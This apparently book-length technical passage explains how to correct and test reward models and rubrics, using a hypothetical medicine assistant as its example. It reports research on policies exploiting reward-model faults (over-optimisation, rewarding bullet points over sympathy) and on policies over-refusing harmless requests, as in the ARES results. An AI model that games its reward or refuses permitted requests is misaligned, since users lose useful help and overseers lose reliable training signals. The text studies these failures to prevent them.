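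Malomgré and Simoens suggest direct checks for rules that are quick to check, and patches for judgements that are too slow to make at every step, such as a person's review. A medicine team could likewise compare doses with the leaflet directly and keep patches for problems only a pharmacist would notice. But all the experiments used quick automatic checkers, so it is still unknown whether patches based on human judgement would work.

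### Inspecting and removing a correction

Each patch has a record of its centre, width, strength, type and source. Other files store the situation that prompted the patch, the rule that situation broke and the result of the test on the demonstrations. A reviewer couldn't learn much from the centre, which in Ant is a list of ten numbers, but could look at the original situation and decide whether the complaint was fair. If it wasn't, deleting the patch removes its effect and leaves the learned model unchanged.

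*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a release process for such changes. Teams group patches into small, signed and numbered batches, introduce them gradually and go back to an earlier version if something breaks. A permanent log lets people trace a decision to the evidence behind it. Malomgré and Simoens say they can't yet provide evidence for all the uses they propose.

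The corrections in PBRR and residual reward models are harder to inspect because g is a neural network. A team can switch off the whole correction by setting g to zero, but it can't delete only the part that came from one mistaken pharmacist. With PBRR, it can remove that pharmacist's comparisons and retrain g, which the method already trains from scratch each round. With any of these methods, a policy already trained on the faulty correction will keep what it learned until the team retrains it or returns to an older version.

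## Retraining a reward model on its failures

An added correction leaves the old reward model's weights unchanged, which works best when the fault is simple. If the faults are scattered across many kinds of question, a team may prefer to change the weights. It can retrain from scratch, starting from the underlying language model and using the old and new comparisons together, or it can fine-tune the existing reward model on the new comparisons.

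Fine-tuning the reward model on new comparisons takes less compute than retraining it from scratch, but the model can forget what it learned from the old ones. A team can limit this by adding a penalty for moving away from the old model, or by replay, which mixes some of the old comparisons in with the new ones.

### How a few corrections can dominate

Suppose the medicine team trained its reward model on 6,000 ordinary comparisons, and pharmacists then supply 300 corrections, each a pair the model ranks wrongly. The corrections make up less than 5% of the combined data, but their influence on training is larger than their share because the Bradley-Terry penalty pushes hardest on pairs the model gets wrong. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gives to the person's choice.

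If the reward model ranks every ordinary pair correctly with a score gap of 2, it gives the preferred response in each pair a probability of 88%, and the loss gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.12. If it ranks every correction wrongly by the same gap, the magnitude is 0.88 for each correction. Teams often repeat rare examples during training (oversampling), which multiplies their effect.

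| Copies of each correction | Total push from corrections | Total push from ordinary pairs | Corrections' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 264 | 715 | 27% |
| 3 | 793 | 715 | 53% |
| 10 | 2,642 | 715 | 79% |

Even when each is copied only three times, 300 corrections outweigh 6,000 comparisons at the start of fine-tuning. Their influence shrinks as the model learns them, but by then the model may have learned a rule that is too general. If the better answer in most corrections happens to be the shorter one, the model may start to prefer short answers to every question.

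### How much old data to keep

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested three ways of combining old and new comparisons over four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a large reward model standing in for human raters chose the better answer to each. The researchers then trained a small reward model, always from the same starting point, on one of three datasets: the newest comparisons only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything collected so far.

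Training on all the comparisons gave the best policies, and the advantage showed by the second round. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from having more data rather than from mixing old and new comparisons. However, training on all of them needs more compute with every round.

Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the policy from its original version each round. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The policies and reward models were very small by current standards, and no humans labelled the data, so the size of these effects may differ for a real assistant.

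### Searching for misranked responses

A team can wait for experts to come across its reward model's mistakes, or it can look for them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, present a search method called REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores:

1. It selects the 5% of training pairs with the lowest penalty, which are the pairs the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence. Earlier work suggested that these pairs have the most influence on what a reward model learns.
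2. For each preferred response, a language model trained on the same preferences writes a new version, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, REFORM takes the five likeliest tokens and picks one that lowers the reward without making the text unnatural. For each rejected response, it does the opposite and looks for a bad version with a high reward.
3. It keeps a good version only if it scores below the original rejected response, and a bad version only if it scores above the original preferred response.
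4. It pairs each good version with the original rejected response, and each bad version with the original preferred response, and labels the pairs accordingly.
5. It trains a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

This added about 10% to each of two datasets of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. No person checks the new labels, so a bad version labelled "good" becomes a wrong correction. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that a team could add human labelling at this point.

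The robustness tests used responses altered by padding, or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the accuracy of the REFORM reward models less than that of the original models, though capitalisation was an exception. REFORM also did better on average than a method that recombines existing responses and needs about eight times as much data as the original set.

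Accuracy on unaltered responses fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. On the second dataset, the researchers also fine-tuned the old reward model on the new pairs alone.

| Reward model | Unaltered pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% |
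| Retrained from scratch on old and new pairs | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned on new pairs | 51.5% |
| Fine-tuned on new pairs, with a penalty for changing its internal representation | 52.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so fine-tuning destroyed nearly everything the reward model had learned. One likely reason is that the old model ranked every new pair wrongly, so fine-tuning could fit them all by reversing the model's preferences. The penalty hardly helped, but Pathmanathan and Huang tried only one kind. They also didn't test replay, so the result is a warning against fine-tuning on corrections alone but doesn't rule out fine-tuning on a mixture of corrections and original data.

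### Repairing the reward model before the policy

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, fine-tuned a reward model on a mixture of data and preserved its general ability. Their method first searches for safety failures in a reward model and the policy trained on it, then sorts them into three groups. In the first group, only the reward model fails, by scoring a harmful response too highly. In the second, only the policy fails, by writing a harmful response that the reward model correctly scores low. The third group contains shared failures, where the policy writes a harmful response and the reward model scores it highly, so further training would reinforce the behaviour.

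The reward model first trains on its own failures and those it shares with the policy. The policy then trains on the prompts behind its own failures and the shared ones, and the repaired reward model scores its responses. Liang and colleagues argue that the reward model has to come first because a faulty one would keep rewarding the behaviour the policy is supposed to lose. Both stages also include general helpfulness data from HelpSteer2 and the FalseReject dataset, which counters the tendency to refuse harmless requests.

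On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of responses, the average safety score rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. On the hardest group of safety questions, the score rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. Scores for chat and reasoning fell by less than half a point. But accuracy on harmless requests fell from 95.2% to 93.4%, so retraining made the reward model slightly too strict despite the added data.

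The table shows how the policy changed. The first two columns give the share of safe responses on two sets of harmful requests, and the last gives the share of harmless requests that the policy refused.

| Repair | HarmBench | StrongReject | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 79% | 7% |
| Reward model and policy, with general safety data | 88% | 94% | 9% |
| Policy only, with ARES data | 86% | 94% | 9% |
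| Reward model and policy, with ARES data | 95% | 97% | 10% |
| The same, without the over-refusal data | Not reported | 99% | 19% |

The last row shows why a safety score alone is not enough to judge a repair. Without the over-refusal data, the policy looked safer on StrongReject but refused almost twice as many harmless requests. Leaving out the general helpfulness data also raised wrong refusals to 14% and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 56% to 51%.

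Repairing both the reward model and the policy worked better than repairing only the policy, but it also used more discovered failures (4,000 rather than 3,000). The extra data probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because repairing both had already reached 91% on HarmBench with 2,000 failures. Liang and colleagues never repaired the policy before the reward model, so the results don't show whether the order matters.

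For the medicine assistant, the equivalent of over-refusal is referring every user to a pharmacist. If the 300 corrections mostly penalize missing referrals, the team should add comparisons on routine questions in which the better answer gives no referral.

### A separate path for failures

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, give failures their own part of the reward model. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. They compared responses from a language model before and after training to make it less toxic, and treated the later response as the preferred one in each of 20,000 pairs. The reward for a response is the sum of two parts:

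reward = base path + failure path

The base path learns from every pair, and the failure path learns only from failures. A failure is a pair that the current reward ranks wrongly or separates by too small a gap. Another version of the method instead uses toxicity labels to find responses with the wrong score. Unlike PBRR, which keeps the old reward fixed, this method trains both parts at the same time. Training minimises

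penalty on all pairs + λ × penalty on failures + (λ / 2) × (size of the failure path's weights)²

The last term discourages large corrections. The weight λ starts at 10 and falls exponentially during training. In the version without toxicity labels, the share of pairs treated as failures also falls, from 20% to zero. Failures therefore affect training most early on, when many are plain mistakes. Later, the pairs that still look like failures are more likely to be near-ties or wrong labels, and the lower weight limits how much the model changes to fit them.

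On 10,000 test examples, the failure-aware reward was right on 1,001 that standard inverse reinforcement learning got wrong and wrong on 457 that the standard method got right, a net gain of 5.4 percentage points. Policies trained on the failure-aware reward gave toxic responses about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the standard reward and 4% for the true reward.

But the recovered scores weren't always closer to the true reward. The version without toxicity labels was the best at separating toxic from non-toxic responses, but its distance from the true scores rose from 0.71 to 0.82. These figures come from the paper's table and contradict its text. Using true labels to find the failures reduced the distance to 0.63. A reward model can therefore become a better classifier while its scores become less accurate, which matters because a policy trains on the scores.

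### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

A reward model can't be right about everything, so it helps to know which errors do the most damage in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that they are the errors among the highest-scoring responses. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to

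e^(score / β)

A smaller β weakens the penalty, so training pushes the policy harder toward high scores. With a β of 0.1, the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability is 148 times as large for a response that scores 1.0 as for one that scores 0.5. As training continues, the policy produces mostly high-scoring responses, and the reward model's mistakes about lower-scoring ones stop mattering.

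Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the effect on the win rate, the chance that the trained policy's response is better than one from the starting policy. Suppose that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the starting policy's responses. The formula then gives these win rates for three reward models:

| Reward model | Mild training (β = 0.1) | Hard training (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
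| Ranks everything correctly | 90% | 98% |
| Reverses the order of the best fifth | 85% | 82% |
| Reverses the order of the other four-fifths | 82% | 98% |

Under mild training, errors among ordinary responses do slightly more harm than errors among the best fifth. Under hard training, errors among ordinary responses do almost no harm, while reversing the best fifth makes the policy worse than it was under mild training, which is over-optimisation. But in the last row, no ordinary response scores as high as the best fifth. If a reward model gives a terrible answer a top score, that error matters as much as any other at the top.

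The experiments used rubrics instead of a reward model. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question and then revised it after seeing two strong responses, adding criteria to tell them apart. In one medical example, two responses had both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included a requirement for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response met.

The best evidence for the argument comes from comparing revisions based on two good responses with revisions based on two excellent ones. The good pair improved accuracy more on weak responses (67.9% against 66.7%), and the excellent pair improved it more on strong responses (45.8% against 42.2%). Policies trained on health questions did better with the excellent pair, winning 26.5% of comparisons with a stronger model, against 22.4% with the good pair. GPT-4.1 also judged those comparisons, but scores on HealthBench, which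 uses physicians' criteria, were higher with the excellent pair too. Part of the gain may have come from the rubric writer copying better medical content from the excellent responses.

Rubrics from four varied pairs of excellent responses raised the win rate to 34.4%. In longer training runs, policies trained on these rubrics maintained their performance for much longer than those trained on the original rubrics, which peaked early and then declined quickly.

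A reward model was harder to improve in this way. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 5,000 pairs of the policy's own responses, then added 5,000 pairs from a much stronger model. The resulting policy's win rate rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, but its HealthBench score stayed at about 0.30. They suspect the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger model's writing. Training on the stronger model's responses alone lowered both results.

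The medicine team should therefore draw its corrections from its own assistant's answers. It could sample 16 answers to each question, score them with the reward model, and ask pharmacists to compare the top two. This would also uncover bad answers with high scores, which the policy is likely to learn next.

### Wrong labels among the corrections

A wrong label on a correction does more damage than a wrong label on an ordinary comparison. An ordinary comparison counts once, and many similar pairs may contradict it if its label is wrong. If the team uses ten copies of each correction, a wrong one counts ten times, and there may be only two or three other corrections on the same subject. In the earlier example, ten copies of a wrong correction initially affect the reward model as much as about 74 ordinary pairs.

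Wrong labels are also more common among disagreements. In the revision set, the expert was wrong in 8 of the 30 disagreements. At that rate, about 80 of the 300 corrections would be wrong, and oversampling them without review would train the reward model to make the pharmacists' mistakes.

A weight that starts high and falls, such as λ, only partly protects against wrong labels. Suppose a tired pharmacist prefers an answer with a dangerous dose, and the reward model confidently prefers the safe one. The algorithm treats this as an obvious failure and gives the wrong label the most weight at the start. Patel and colleagues prove that extra constraints from failures narrow the range of rewards that fit the data, but a constraint from a wrong label can exclude the correct reward.

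Checking labels is therefore more useful than refining the weights. In *ARES*, three reviewers checked a sample of responses and agreed with 96% of the AI judge's "unsafe" labels. A 4% error rate is tolerable when each case counts once, but more serious if the team repeats each case ten times. The medicine team should have a second pharmacist label every correction independently, and shouldn't oversample pairs on which the two pharmacists still disagree.

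The team can then train separate reward models with one, three and ten copies of each correction and compare them on the selection set. If three copies fix nearly as many errors as ten, the team should use three, because any wrong labels the second pharmacist missed will do less harm.

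## Testing a revision on held-out cases

The medicine team used the selection set to choose its new clauses, so it needs an unbiased score from the test set. The score is unbiased only if nobody has used the test cases, or near-copies of them, to write or choose the revision.

### Splitting by source, user and time

Many users ask the same question in almost the same words, and the assistant gives them almost the same answer. If the revision set contains one question about taking ibuprofen with food and the test set contains another, an edit that fixes the first will also fix the second. The test score will then rise even if the edit helps with nothing else. Assigning single cases to the sets at random makes such leaks likely, so the team assigns whole groups:

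1. It links cases from the same source, such as one conversation or a standard question that many people copy from a website. Software that compares texts can find most of these.
2. It links all cases from the same user, who may ask about the same illness and medicines for months.
3. It puts each linked group entirely in one set.
4. It reserves the most recent groups for the test set, because the new rubric will judge future questions. If a user wrote both before and after the cut-off date, the team drops the earlier cases.

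How broadly to define a source depends on how future cases will differ from the existing ones. If all questions about a given medicine, such as ibuprofen, go into the same set, the test measures how well the revision works on medicines nobody considered while writing it. A team that is about to cover new medicines needs this harder test. If most future questions will be about the same medicines, splitting by conversation, user and date is enough.

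### Why the test set needs agreements

A revision can only break verdicts that were right before, so the test set keeps its 85 agreements as well as its 15 disagreements. Suppose the final revision combines the new wording of clauses 1 and 4 with a new judge prompt for the clear clauses that the judge misapplied. These are the invented results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
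| Old version right | 82 | 3 |
| Old version wrong | 9 | 6 |

The revision mends 9 verdicts and breaks 3, so errors fall from 15 to 9.

The measured gain also depends on the proportion of disagreements in the test set. The revision fixes 60% of disagreements and breaks 3.5% of agreements. On a test set with 50 of each, it would fix 30 and break about 2, an apparent gain of 28 percentage points. In ordinary use, where 15% of cases are disagreements, the gain is (0.15 × 60%) − (0.85 × 3.5%), or about 6 points. A team that deliberately collects extra disagreements has to weight its results by the proportions found in ordinary use.

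### The paired test

Both versions judged the same 100 cases, so the team should compare them case by case. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit of a document dataset, points out that a test designed for two separate samples would be invalid here and less able to detect a difference. The usual choice is McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models on Yiddish. This test uses only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't favour either version.

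That leaves 12 cases. If the two versions were equally good, each case would be as likely to be a verdict the revision corrected as one it made wrong, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of at least 9 heads in 12 tosses is 299 / 4,096, or 0.073. Doubling this to include equally large results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.15. The revision may well be better, but two equally good rubrics would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

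At the same rates, 400 cases would give 36 mended verdicts and 12 broken ones, for a p-value of about 0.0007. Leaks can change the result a lot when the counts are small. If three of the original nine mended cases were near-copies of cases in the revision set, the count would be 6 mended against 3 broken, with a p-value of 0.51.

The team should choose the test before it sees the results, because the choice can change the p-value. A common approximation gives 0.08 for the 9 mended and 3 broken verdicts, while the exact test gives 0.15. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test when the two methods being compared differ on fewer than 25 cases and a corrected approximation otherwise. If the team tests several revisions, it also has to correct for the number of comparisons. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) does this for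 three prompts with the Holm-Bonferroni procedure, which requires the smallest of three p-values to be below 0.05 / 3, the next below 0.05 / 2 and the last below 0.05.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, it works out as

N = 7.85 × (m + k − (m − k)²) / (m − k)²

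where m is the share of verdicts that the revision mends and k the share that it breaks. With m = 0.09 and k = 0.03, the team needs about 254 cases. Published rankings often fall short of this standard. On one public leaderboard of language models, 11 of 40 comparisons had too few questions for the gap they displayed. Kotawala also warns against adapting a calculator designed for separate samples. In one example, a natural shortcut with three common tools gives 515 cases when the comparison needs 1,028.

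### Labelling only the changed verdicts

When both versions give an answer the same pass-or-fail verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the expert label doesn't affect this comparison. The team can therefore run both versions on 1,000 new answers and have pharmacists label only those where the verdicts differ. At the same rates, that would be about 120 answers, and the paired test would be as informative as if the pharmacists had labelled all 1,000.

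The pharmacists shouldn't know which version gave which verdict. They also need to label a random sample of the answers whose verdicts didn't change, since checking only the changed verdicts would miss mistakes that both versions make.

Having a second pharmacist check the changed verdicts also takes little work, since the original test has only 12 of them. A wrong label makes a fixed verdict count as broken, or a broken one count as fixed. If the second pharmacist found one mistake among the nine verdicts counted as fixed, the count would go from 9 against 3 to 8 against 4.

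### Intervals and clusters

A p-value doesn't show how large the improvement might be. A paired bootstrap interval does, and the team can calculate it as follows:

1. Give each case a score of +1 if the revision mends its verdict, −1 if the revision breaks it, and 0 if neither happens.
2. Draw 100 cases at random from the 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
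3. Average the scores of the cases drawn.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

For the medicine test, the interval runs from about 1 point worse to 13 points better. With 400 cases at the same rates, it would run from about 3 to 9 points better. Drawing whole cases keeps each case's old and new results paired, whereas drawing separate samples for the two versions would usually make the interval too wide. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 cases, the method's false-positive rate was within 1 percentage point of the intended 5%. The method also works for graded scores, which McNemar's test can't handle.

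The method assumes that the cases are independent. If five answers rely on the same leaflet, one edit may mend all five, and they provide less evidence than five unrelated answers. The remedy is to draw whole groups instead of single cases in step 2. The approximate loss of information is given by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups

The correlation here is between the scores from step 1. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 400 cases give about as much information as 222 independent ones. The interval for 400 cases would widen to about 1.5 to 10.5 points.

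Even a small correlation between questions in the same group matters when the groups are large. Kotawala examined neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. One pair was 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to establish. But much of the gap came from particular subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, it raised the number of questions needed to 13,621, more than the test contains. Accounting for subjects increased the number of unresolved pairs from four of nine to six. Other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine unresolved, so the choice of groups adds uncertainty.

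### Wrong passes and wrong fails

An overall gain can hide a rise in the more dangerous kind of mistake. The experts passed 87 of the 100 test answers and failed 13. Suppose the errors divide like this:

| | Old version | Mended | Newly broken | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers wrongly failed | 11 of 87 | 7 | 1 | 5 of 87 |
| Bad answers wrongly passed | 4 of 13 | 2 | 2 | 4 of 13 |

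The net gain comes entirely from good answers that no longer fail. Like the original, the revision passes four bad answers, though two of them are different. With only 13 bad answers, the test can't rule out that the revision is much worse at catching them. To estimate within 10 percentage points how often bad answers pass, the team would need about 80 bad answers, which means more than 600 randomly chosen cases. It could instead collect extra bad answers and report the error rates for good and bad answers separately.

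Someone also has to read the two bad answers that the revision newly passes. Suppose that in one, a user who drinks heavily asks about paracetamol, and the answer doesn't suggest speaking to a pharmacist. The list in the new clause 4 doesn't mention alcohol. Adding alcohol to the list is sensible, but once the team edits the rubric because of a test case, the test set can no longer give an unbiased score for the new wording.

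### How repeated use wears out a test set

Suppose ten revisions all have a true accuracy of 85%, no better than the old rubric. On 100 cases, each measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average score 1.54 standard deviations, or about 5.5 points, above 85%. That is nearly as much as the 6-point gain in the medicine test.

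Real revisions share most of their errors with the old rubric, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If each revision changes only 4 verdicts in 100, and each change is equally likely to fix an error or introduce one, the best of ten revisions will still appear about 3 points better than the old rubric.

Reusing held-out cases does more damage when each new revision depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with artificial data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then kept the features that appeared to predict the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. It was over 63% accurate on the held-out cases, even though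 there were 10,000 of them, because the researchers had already used those cases to choose the features.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that limits what a team can learn from its held-out cases. The team sees its working data freely but can query the held-out set only through the algorithm. For a rubric, it would work like this:

1. Before the first query, the team sets a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget for the number of times a rubric may overfit.
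2. For each new rubric, the algorithm calculates accuracy on the revision set and on the held-out set.
3. It compares the gap between these two figures with the threshold, after adding noise to the threshold.
4. If the gap is smaller, it returns only the accuracy on the revision set.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
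6. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a rubric scores 92% on the revision set and 91% on the held-out set, Thresholdout would probably return 92%. If the rubric scores 96% and 86%, Thresholdout would return a score close to 86%, and the team would know that the rubric had overfitted to the revision set. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false gain.

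The guarantee needs far more data than the medicine team has. The theorem requires about a million held-out cases to test ten rubrics with answers accurate to within 10 points at 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used looser settings with 10,000 cases in their experiment.

Even with looser settings, a held-out set of 100 cases would be too small. With 200 revision cases and 100 held-out cases, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 4 points between the two accuracies over a third of the time, even for a rubric that hadn't overfitted, so the budget would soon run out. When the algorithm returns the revision-set accuracy, that figure may also differ from the held-out accuracy by roughly the threshold, which is a lot when the gain being tested is 6 points.

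Another of their methods, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no. The medicine team could ask a colleague to keep the test set and report whether each revision meets a fixed release standard, stopping at the first yes. Until then every answer is no, so the team learns very little about the cases. If a useless revision has a 0.5% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that at least one of ten useless revisions passes is at most 5%. But with only 100 cases, such a strict standard would also reject many good revisions.

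Using fresh test cases is simpler than using Thresholdout, and pharmacists need to label only the cases whose verdicts changed and a small random sample of the rest. After each test, the team can move the used cases into the revision set and learn from them for later revisions. Thresholdout makes more sense for a team with a very large held-out set that it can't replace.

### Selecting and testing in the autoresearch study

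*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a rubric study by researchers at Meta and several universities, shows how selection and testing differ in practice. The researchers wanted to train a model to write missing sections of academic papers, but existing AI judges were a poor guide. When asked directly which version was better, the judges chose a model's section over the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, they scored the model's section higher every time.

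Li and colleagues improved the prompt that generates the rubrics. They had 52 examples from 13 papers and used 8 papers for training and 5 for validation, so sections of the same paper stayed in the same set. In each of seven rounds, they gave an optimiser model the training examples on which the rubrics failed, and it proposed a new prompt. They aimed to raise the human-written section's score relative to the model-written section's. On the validation papers, the human score minus the model score rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76 in the fifth round.

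The peak is a selection score, the best of several scores on five papers, so it is probably somewhat too high. A 7-point change is much larger than the effect of luck in the medicine example, but the scales differ and five papers is a small sample. The researchers also set aside 60 story examples and 60 Wikipedia examples for final testing, in addition to 20 and 12 for validation. Scores on the final-test examples don't have this upward bias, provided that nobody used those examples to choose a prompt.

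They then trained a model on the rubrics. After the first round of training, they compared its scores under three sets of rubrics, on a scale where the human sections score 10.

| Rubrics | Before training | After training on round 1 | After training on rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Round 2 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Round 3 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round of training, the model did much better on the round 1 rubrics, but it got worse in other ways measured by the round 2 rubrics and showed no overall change on the round 3 rubrics. After training on both earlier rounds, it improved to 9.6 on round 3. This is the fairest of the final scores because the model had never trained on round 3, and it only equals Claude 5.5 Opus's score. However, all three sets of rubrics came from the same method, so they may miss the same problems.

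Human readers provide a more independent check. In a blind comparison on the researchers' own papers, they preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. Chance would rarely produce such a result, although the study was small and the readers were assessing their own method. The result shows that training helped, but not how much the rubric revision contributed, because the untrained model hadn't been trained on the original rubrics either. To measure that, the researchers would have to compare a model trained on the original rubrics with one trained on the revised rubrics.

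### Why accuracy on pairs doesn't settle the matter

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on pairs and the quality of the policy it produces. The gap can be large. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that judge pairs and explain their choices.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
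| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Policy trained with it | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily for both policies, so neither the accuracy nor the training curve showed a problem. Lai and colleagues then compared the judges' reasons with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that didn't match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one illustration, a judge rightly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

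This evidence comes from one pair of judges, and Gemini 3 Pro both supplied the reference explanations and checked the reasons against them. The explanation for the difference between the policies is therefore less certain than the difference itself. Still, it gives the medicine team a reason to keep checking clause verdicts during testing, since a judge can fail a bad answer for the wrong reason.

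Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. If a reward model scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the right order, its ranking is perfect, but the policy gets only a weak training signal toward the best one. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a perfectly accurate reward model with closely spaced scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones.

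Which errors matter also depends on the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that errors on responses the policy almost never writes have little effect. It also shows that scoring a mediocre response too low can help. Suppose the medicine assistant usually replies "ask your pharmacist", which is safe but not very useful. A moderate score could keep the policy repeating this reply for a long time, while an unfairly low score would push it towards better answers. The paper's measures, which weight ranking errors by their likely harm, usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

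*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy was useful mainly for identifying bad reward models, because above a fairly low level, higher benchmark scores barely improved the trained policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts. The medicine team could therefore see a gain on its test pairs while its assistant stayed the same or got worse.

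### Comparing the outputs

The direct test is to use both rewards and compare what they produce. There is a cheap version that needs no training, called best-of-N selection:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 200 new questions.
2. The old reward picks the best of the 16, and so does the new one.
3. Where the picks differ, pharmacists see both answers in random order, without knowing which reward chose which. They say which is better and mark any dangerous mistake.
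4. The team applies the paired test to their preferences.

If the two rewards pick different answers on 80 questions and the pharmacists prefer the new reward's pick on 50 of them, the p-value is about 0.03. The team should count dangerous mistakes separately, because the pharmacists could prefer most of the new reward's picks for their clarity even if a few recommend an overdose.

Best-of-N can only select from answers that the current policy already writes. Training can lead the policy to answers it would almost never have written before, including ones that exploit a fault in the reward. Before a major release, the team should therefore train two policies, one on each reward, from the same starting point and with the same questions and number of steps, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Pharmacists then compare the policies' answers blind, as before, at several points during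 training in case one policy peaks early and then declines.

A team that uses its rubric only for oversight can skip the training runs.

### A release checklist

1. **Freeze both versions.** Record the rubric or reward model, the judge, its prompt and its settings. Write down the release standard before anyone opens the test set.
2. **Check for leaks.** Search for near-copies of test cases in the revision and selection sets, and confirm that nobody has used the test set before.
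3. **Run a control edit.** Have the same editor rewrite a randomly chosen clause that nobody has faulted, as Han and Kim did, and run that version on the same cases. If it improves agreement as much as the revision does, the gain probably doesn't come from fixing the fault.
4. **Compare case by case.** Report mended and broken verdicts, the paired test, an interval that allows for groups, and separate error rates for good and bad answers.
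5. **Recheck the changed verdicts.** A second pharmacist labels them without seeing either version's verdict.
6. **Protect the cornerstone cases.** Reject the revision if it gives a wrong verdict on any of them.
7. **Compare the outputs.** If the revision will train a policy, complete the blind review first.
8. **Start small.** Use the revision on a small share of answers, and keep the old version ready.
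9. **Set a reason to roll back.** For example, pharmacists audit 200 answers that the new version passed. At the old error rate of 5%, they would expect to find about 10 bad ones, and 17 or more would turn up only about one time in 40. The team returns to the old version if they find 17, or if they find a single dangerous overdose. If it has already trained a policy on the new version, it restores the old policy too.

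## Measuring how far the criteria have moved

The revision in the medicine test reduced errors from 15 to 9 on 100 answers, but very different revisions could have done the same. One might correct six verdicts and leave the other 94 unchanged. Another might correct all 15 errors and introduce nine new ones, changing 24 verdicts.

Accuracy can also stay the same when a revision removes something the experts care about. If none of the test answers involves a serious interaction, deleting clause 2 may not change any verdicts, but the rubric would no longer express what the pharmacists meant. A team can look for such changes in the rubric's text, the verdicts, the reward scores and the assistant's behaviour.

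### Changes to the text and rules

Counting the words that changed is the simplest measure, but it doesn't reliably show how much the meaning changed. Replacing "within" with "outside" reverses clause 1, and a copy-editor could reword all five clauses without changing any verdict.

Wogulis and Pazzani (1993), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Theory Revision Systems*, define the distance between two sets of rules as the smallest number of edits to conditions that turns one set into the other. This lets people check claims that a repair program makes few changes. For example, PTR's repair of the soft-drink theory added one condition (celebrity endorsement) and deleted another (superior flavour), so the distance between the original and repaired theories is 2.

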